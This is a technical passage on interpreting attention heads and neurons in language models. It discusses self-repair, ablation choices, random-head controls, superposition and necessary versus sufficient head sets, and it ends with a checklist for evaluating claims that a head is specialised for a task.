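Part of the effect called self-repair may already be present in the intact model rather than being a response to damage. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared the vectors that neighbouring layers add to the residual stream in ordinary runs. In five of seven model families, these vectors pointed in partly opposite directions. Their average cosine similarity was about −0.2, on a scale from 1 for the same direction to −1 for opposite directions. If both vectors are equally long, the next layer removes about a fifth of what the previous one wrote. This correction grows with the previous layer's contribution, so removing that contribution should shrink the correction, which would look like repair.

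GPT-2 was one of the two families without this pattern, so it can't explain the backups in the name task. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, propose a more general account. They gave four models pairs of true and false statements that differed in one detail and asked for a verdict. In each model, one or two neurons, single units of a feed-forward block, accounted for 53% to 57% of the verdict. Instead of deleting these core neurons, Ahmad and colleagues moved their activation in steps towards its value on the opposite statement. The dose λ is 1 for the normal activation, 0 for the midpoint and −1 for the value on the opposite statement. For a later unit r, they found approximately

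contribution of r to the verdict = ownᵣ + γᵣλ

A unit with a negative slope γ is called a counterweight because it supports the verdict more as the core's signal weakens. If own is 1 and γ is −3, the unit contributes −2 in the normal run, 1 at the midpoint and 4 at full reversal. These values lie on one straight line, so the increase doesn't require a separate mechanism that activates when the core fails. Of 81 later units, 68 had a reliable slope, and 52 of those were counterweights.

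Rushing and Nanda had considered self-repair too noisy to have a single explanation. Ahmad and colleagues claim to have found one, but their evidence is narrow. They studied one task at one position in the text, and mostly units smaller than heads, chosen because they write words connected with truth and falsehood. In GPT-2 Small's name task, seven of the ten heads they could test followed the line, all as counterweights. On both accounts, a drop in performance depends on how later components respond as well as on the head's own contribution.

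### Removing a function or breaking the model

Ahmad and colleagues' dose also helps explain why different knock-outs give different results. If a neuron's activation is 3 on a true statement and 1 on its false counterpart, the midpoint of 2 favours neither verdict.

| Replacement | New activation | Dose |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 1 |
| Average over many statements, say 2.2 | 2.2 | 0.2 |
| Value on the false statement | 1 | −1 |
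| Zero | 0 | −2 |

Here zeroing deletes the signal and also pushes the neuron past its value on the false statement. If the two activations were 3.1 and 2.9, zeroing would amount to a dose of −30. The same operation can therefore be mild on one prompt and extreme on another. Zeroing a head has the same problem, although one number cannot describe the dose because a head writes a whole vector.

Zeroing also tends to shorten the residual stream. Before its last step, the model divides the stream by a number proportional to its length, so shortening the stream amplifies everything left in it. If a head supplies 0.5 of a score of 10 and removing it shortens the stream by 2%, the remaining 9.5 becomes 9.5 / 0.98, or about 9.7, and the score falls by about 0.3 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate, very roughly, that this rescaling can offset about 30% of a head's direct effect. They tested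 one head of Pythia-160M on the tokens where it contributed most. Rescaling amplified the rest of the stream in 100% of cases with zeroing, 99% with mean ablation and 91% with resampling.

They therefore recommend avoiding zeros or holding the normalisation fixed. When Gong and colleagues held it fixed, the backup heads stood out even more clearly, so rescaling had not created them. Ahmad and colleagues attribute at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked to rescaling. The importance of rescaling evidently depends on the task and the unit, so researchers need to measure it in each case.

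*Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) prunes a model to keep only the components a task needs. It reports that the pruned model had to keep more components to perform well when the outputs of the others were set to zero than when they were set to their averages. Some of the extra components may have been needed only because the zeros disrupted later layers.

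Resampling results depend on which prompt supplies the replacement, so *The Hydra Effect* averages over 15 replacements. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) proposes finding the constant output that harms the model least by gradient descent. Any damage that remains with this constant must come from losing information that varies between prompts, not from a badly chosen replacement.

The best constant can still preserve a head's signal for the task, as an average can, unless the experimenter fits the constant to prompts from many tasks. Every replacement has some drawback, so a result is more convincing if it holds with several, as it did for Bair and colleagues' mathematics heads.

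### When random heads also do damage

*Identifying Crucial Attention Heads for Multilingual Language Models* (Patel, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026) shows how much difference a random-head control can make. The study covers retrieval heads, which attend to a passage in a long text while the model copies it, and retrieval-transition heads, which attend to a word in one language while the model writes its translation. The table gives Llama-3.1-8B's average accuracy on school-level word problems in English, Chinese, German and Swahili. The intact model scored 60.7%.

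| Heads masked | Random | Retrieval | Retrieval-transition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 54.2% | 58.7% | 22.8% |
| 25 | 52.0% | 38.9% | 6.7% |
| 50 | 42.0% | 13.1% | 2.5% |

Masking 50 retrieval heads lowered the model's score by 47.6 points, while masking 50 random heads lowered it by 18.7. Only the difference of 28.9 points is evidence that the model depends on retrieval heads more than on other heads. When only 15 heads were masked, masking random heads lowered the score more than masking retrieval heads. Masking transition heads lowered the score far more than masking the same number of random heads, however many were masked.

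The averages also hide large differences between languages. With 50 random heads masked, accuracy fell from 73.2% to 67.2% in English and from 48% to 14% in Swahili. Almost any intervention may badly damage a weaker ability. A much larger drop in Swahili than in English therefore doesn't show that the masked heads specialise in Swahili, because masking random heads produces the same pattern. Each task or language needs its own random-head control.

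A single random set is not enough either. In Qwen2.5-7B, masking 15 random heads lowered the score by 5.5 points, while masking 25 lowered it by only 1.4, which makes sense only if random sets differ a lot. In Llama-3.1-8B, about one in ten random sets of 50 heads would contain L1H29 or L1H31, the universal heads that word problems depend on. Drawing several random sets, as Basile and colleagues did, reduces these problems.

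Another doubt is whether the masking in Patel and colleagues' experiment removes a head's output. They describe setting all of a head's attention scores to the same large negative number, so that its weights approach zero. But softmax gives equal scores equal weights, and the weights always add up to 1. With four positions, each would receive a quarter. Unless the program differs from this description, a masked head still adds an average of the values from the whole text to the residual stream. The experiment would then show what happens when heads can no longer select information, rather than when their outputs disappear.

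Examining the wrong answers also helps. Patel and colleagues took questions that Qwen2.5-7B answered correctly when intact but incorrectly with either retrieval heads or transition heads masked, and had another language model classify the errors. On German exam questions, 13% of the errors were incoherent with retrieval heads masked, compared with 64% with transition heads masked. The transition heads therefore matter a great deal, but partly because the model needs them to write coherent German, and it will fail at reasoning too if it can't write a sentence.

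### One head with several jobs, one job across several heads

Knocking out a head removes everything it does, even if it serves unrelated purposes. Some of Ahmad and colleagues' units are individual output channels of heads. In Llama-3-8B, one channel of head 27 in layer 28 is wired to lower the score of "true" when its activation is positive, and another is wired to raise it. If both are active, removing the head removes two opposite effects, so the net change may be small. The wiring doesn't show how much the model uses either channel, but it shows why a small knock-out effect doesn't mean a head is idle.

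A head's function can also depend on the text. Rushing and Nanda note that GPT-2 Small's backup heads are the ones that copy names in some ordinary texts. They act as backups only in prompts where other heads do the copying. Individual heads have a large direct effect on few tokens, so an average over a benchmark can hide a function that a head rarely performs.

The opposite problem arises when several heads share a job. Suppose three heads support three tasks as follows:

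| Head | Translation | Rhyme | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Every task receives support of 2 from each of two heads, for a total of 4. Removing any head halves the support for two tasks, so no head is task-specific. The tasks may still be separate inside the model, if each head's outputs for its two tasks point in different directions. Removing only the translation direction from heads 1 and 2 would then not affect rhyme or dates. Researchers call this superposition when a network represents more features than it has units and spreads them over shared units.

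Sparse autoencoders are a common tool for finding such directions. They are trained networks that approximate a vector as the sum of a few directions from a large learned collection:

output = error + β₁v₁ + β₂v₂ + …

Here each v is a direction and each β is its strength. The method could in principle recover "translation" as one direction spread over heads 1 and 2 if it were applied to the outputs of several heads together. But a direction in one layer's output may not persist in later layers. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that layers often add content that the next layer removes, which could help explain why descriptions of these directions often fit poorly. A direction with a clear label therefore needs the same causal tests as a head.

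### Few necessary heads, many sufficient sets

Knock-outs tend to identify a handful of heads for a task, while gate fitting selects hundreds, and different ones each time. These results are compatible because several sets of heads can each be sufficient for the same task, and only the heads that belong to all of them are necessary. For example, if heads a and b together can do a task, and so can a and c, then only a is necessary, because the model can use either b or c.

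Different methods can give different but correct counts of "the heads for the task" because each defines the phrase differently. Suppose a task needs head a and one head from each of ten pairs. The smallest sufficient sets then have 11 heads each, and there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 of them. Knocking out one head at a time finds only head a. A gate fit that closes every unnecessary head keeps 11, and the heads kept across repeated fits eventually include all 21.

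An engineer can disable the ability by removing head a or both heads of any one pair. Removing one head from each of the ten pairs would not affect it.

Real models are less clear-cut because performance is a matter of degree, and the number of heads that appear to matter depends on how researchers measure it. Suppose that the right answer leads the wrong one by a margin of 3, and that 60 heads each contribute 0.05. Removing any one of them leaves a margin of 2.95, so the model still answers correctly and, by accuracy, none of the 60 is necessary. But the log-probability of the right answer falls slightly each time, and a sufficiently precise measurement would count all 60 as helpful. In the name task, the model still answers a prompt with the average margin correctly after losing the three main heads, but the probability of the right name, considering only the two names, falls from 92.9%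 to 90.8%.

For long answers, accuracy can be a more sensitive measure than the average log-probability per token. A model that must produce 100 correct tokens in a row, with a 99.9% chance of getting each one right, succeeds 90% of the time. If the chance per token falls to 99%, it succeeds only 37% of the time, though the average log-probability hardly changes.

Removing heads may cause slight general damage that ruins long solutions to mathematics problems but leaves multiple-choice scores intact, which would make the removed heads look specific to mathematics. The universal head L1H31 may be an example, since it matters far more for word problems than for multiple-choice exam questions. Comparing mathematics with another task that requires long answers, such as programming, is a better test of specificity.

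### Heads or feed-forward layers?

Heads may also be the wrong place to look for task specialisation. In pruning experiments on Meta's OPT and Galactica models, programming was easier to separate from ordinary text in the feed-forward layers than in attention, which suggests that feed-forward layers are more task-specific and heads more general. However, the units to prune were chosen by comparing their activity on the two kinds of text, and a unit's activity is a weak guide to how much the model depends on it. A better way of choosing attention units might have narrowed the gap.

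Li and Subramani's sets consisted largely of feed-forward blocks and were barely specific to their tasks. This may not contradict the point above, because they removed whole blocks. Each feed-forward block in Llama-7B has 11,008 neurons, so a block could serve every task even if each of its neurons served only one. Individual neurons can be much more task-specific than whole blocks, as Ahmad and colleagues' core neurons suggest.

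In arithmetic, heads fetch the numbers and feed-forward blocks calculate the result. Other tasks may divide the work similarly. Fetching a number is useful for more tasks than adding two numbers, so heads would specialise mainly by the information they move, and neurons by what the model does with it. A fair test would compare groups of heads and neurons whose removal equally harms performance on ordinary text, and measure which groups differ more between tasks.

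### Does finding a function show where to edit?

Even when an experimenter has correctly located the heads a task needs, those heads may not be the best place to change the model. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether the layers that carry a stored fact are the best ones to edit. They used a form of activation patching to find those layers, then tried to overwrite the fact by editing the feed-forward weights of different layers. The patching results were almost useless for predicting which edits would work. In one variant of the editing task, the patching results were somewhat related to editing success, but the choice of layer was a far better predictor.

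One reply is that patching locates information the intact model uses, whereas an edit adds new information that later layers may be able to use wherever it enters. Location should then matter more for removing an ability than for adding one, and the results on heads fit this. In the LoFiT experiments, training random heads achieved most of the gain from training selected ones. Removing random heads from Llama-3.1-8B, however, did far less harm than removing its mathematics heads.

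This comparison is across different models and tasks, so it is suggestive at best. LoFiT also selects heads by what training on the task changes, which is different from finding the heads that matter for the task in the original model. A direct test would train heads chosen by knock-out and compare the results with those from training heads chosen by LoFiT and heads chosen at random.

Corrections by later layers also complicate steering. If a layer removes more when the layer before it writes more, doubling a head's output may have less than double the effect. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that this helps explain why steering often requires very strong interventions. Experimenters can't infer an effective strength from the size of the head's normal contribution, so they have to find it by testing both the intended behaviour and unrelated tasks.

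### A checklist for claims about specialised heads

1. Does the evidence include an intervention, or only attention patterns, activity or a classifier's accuracy?
2. Do the chosen heads have a larger effect than several random sets of the same size from the same layers, and is there such a control for every task?
3. Does the result hold with averages or resampled outputs as well as zeros?
4. Does the model keep its performance on unrelated tasks of similar difficulty, with answers of similar length and format?
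5. Are the wrong answers still coherent, and does the model still follow the required format?
6. Did the experimenters look for backups after removing the first heads, and repeat any fitting from different starting points?
7. Do the same heads matter on another dataset for the task, including one with a different layout?
8. Does the claim say whether the heads are necessary, sufficient or only helpful, and by what measure?
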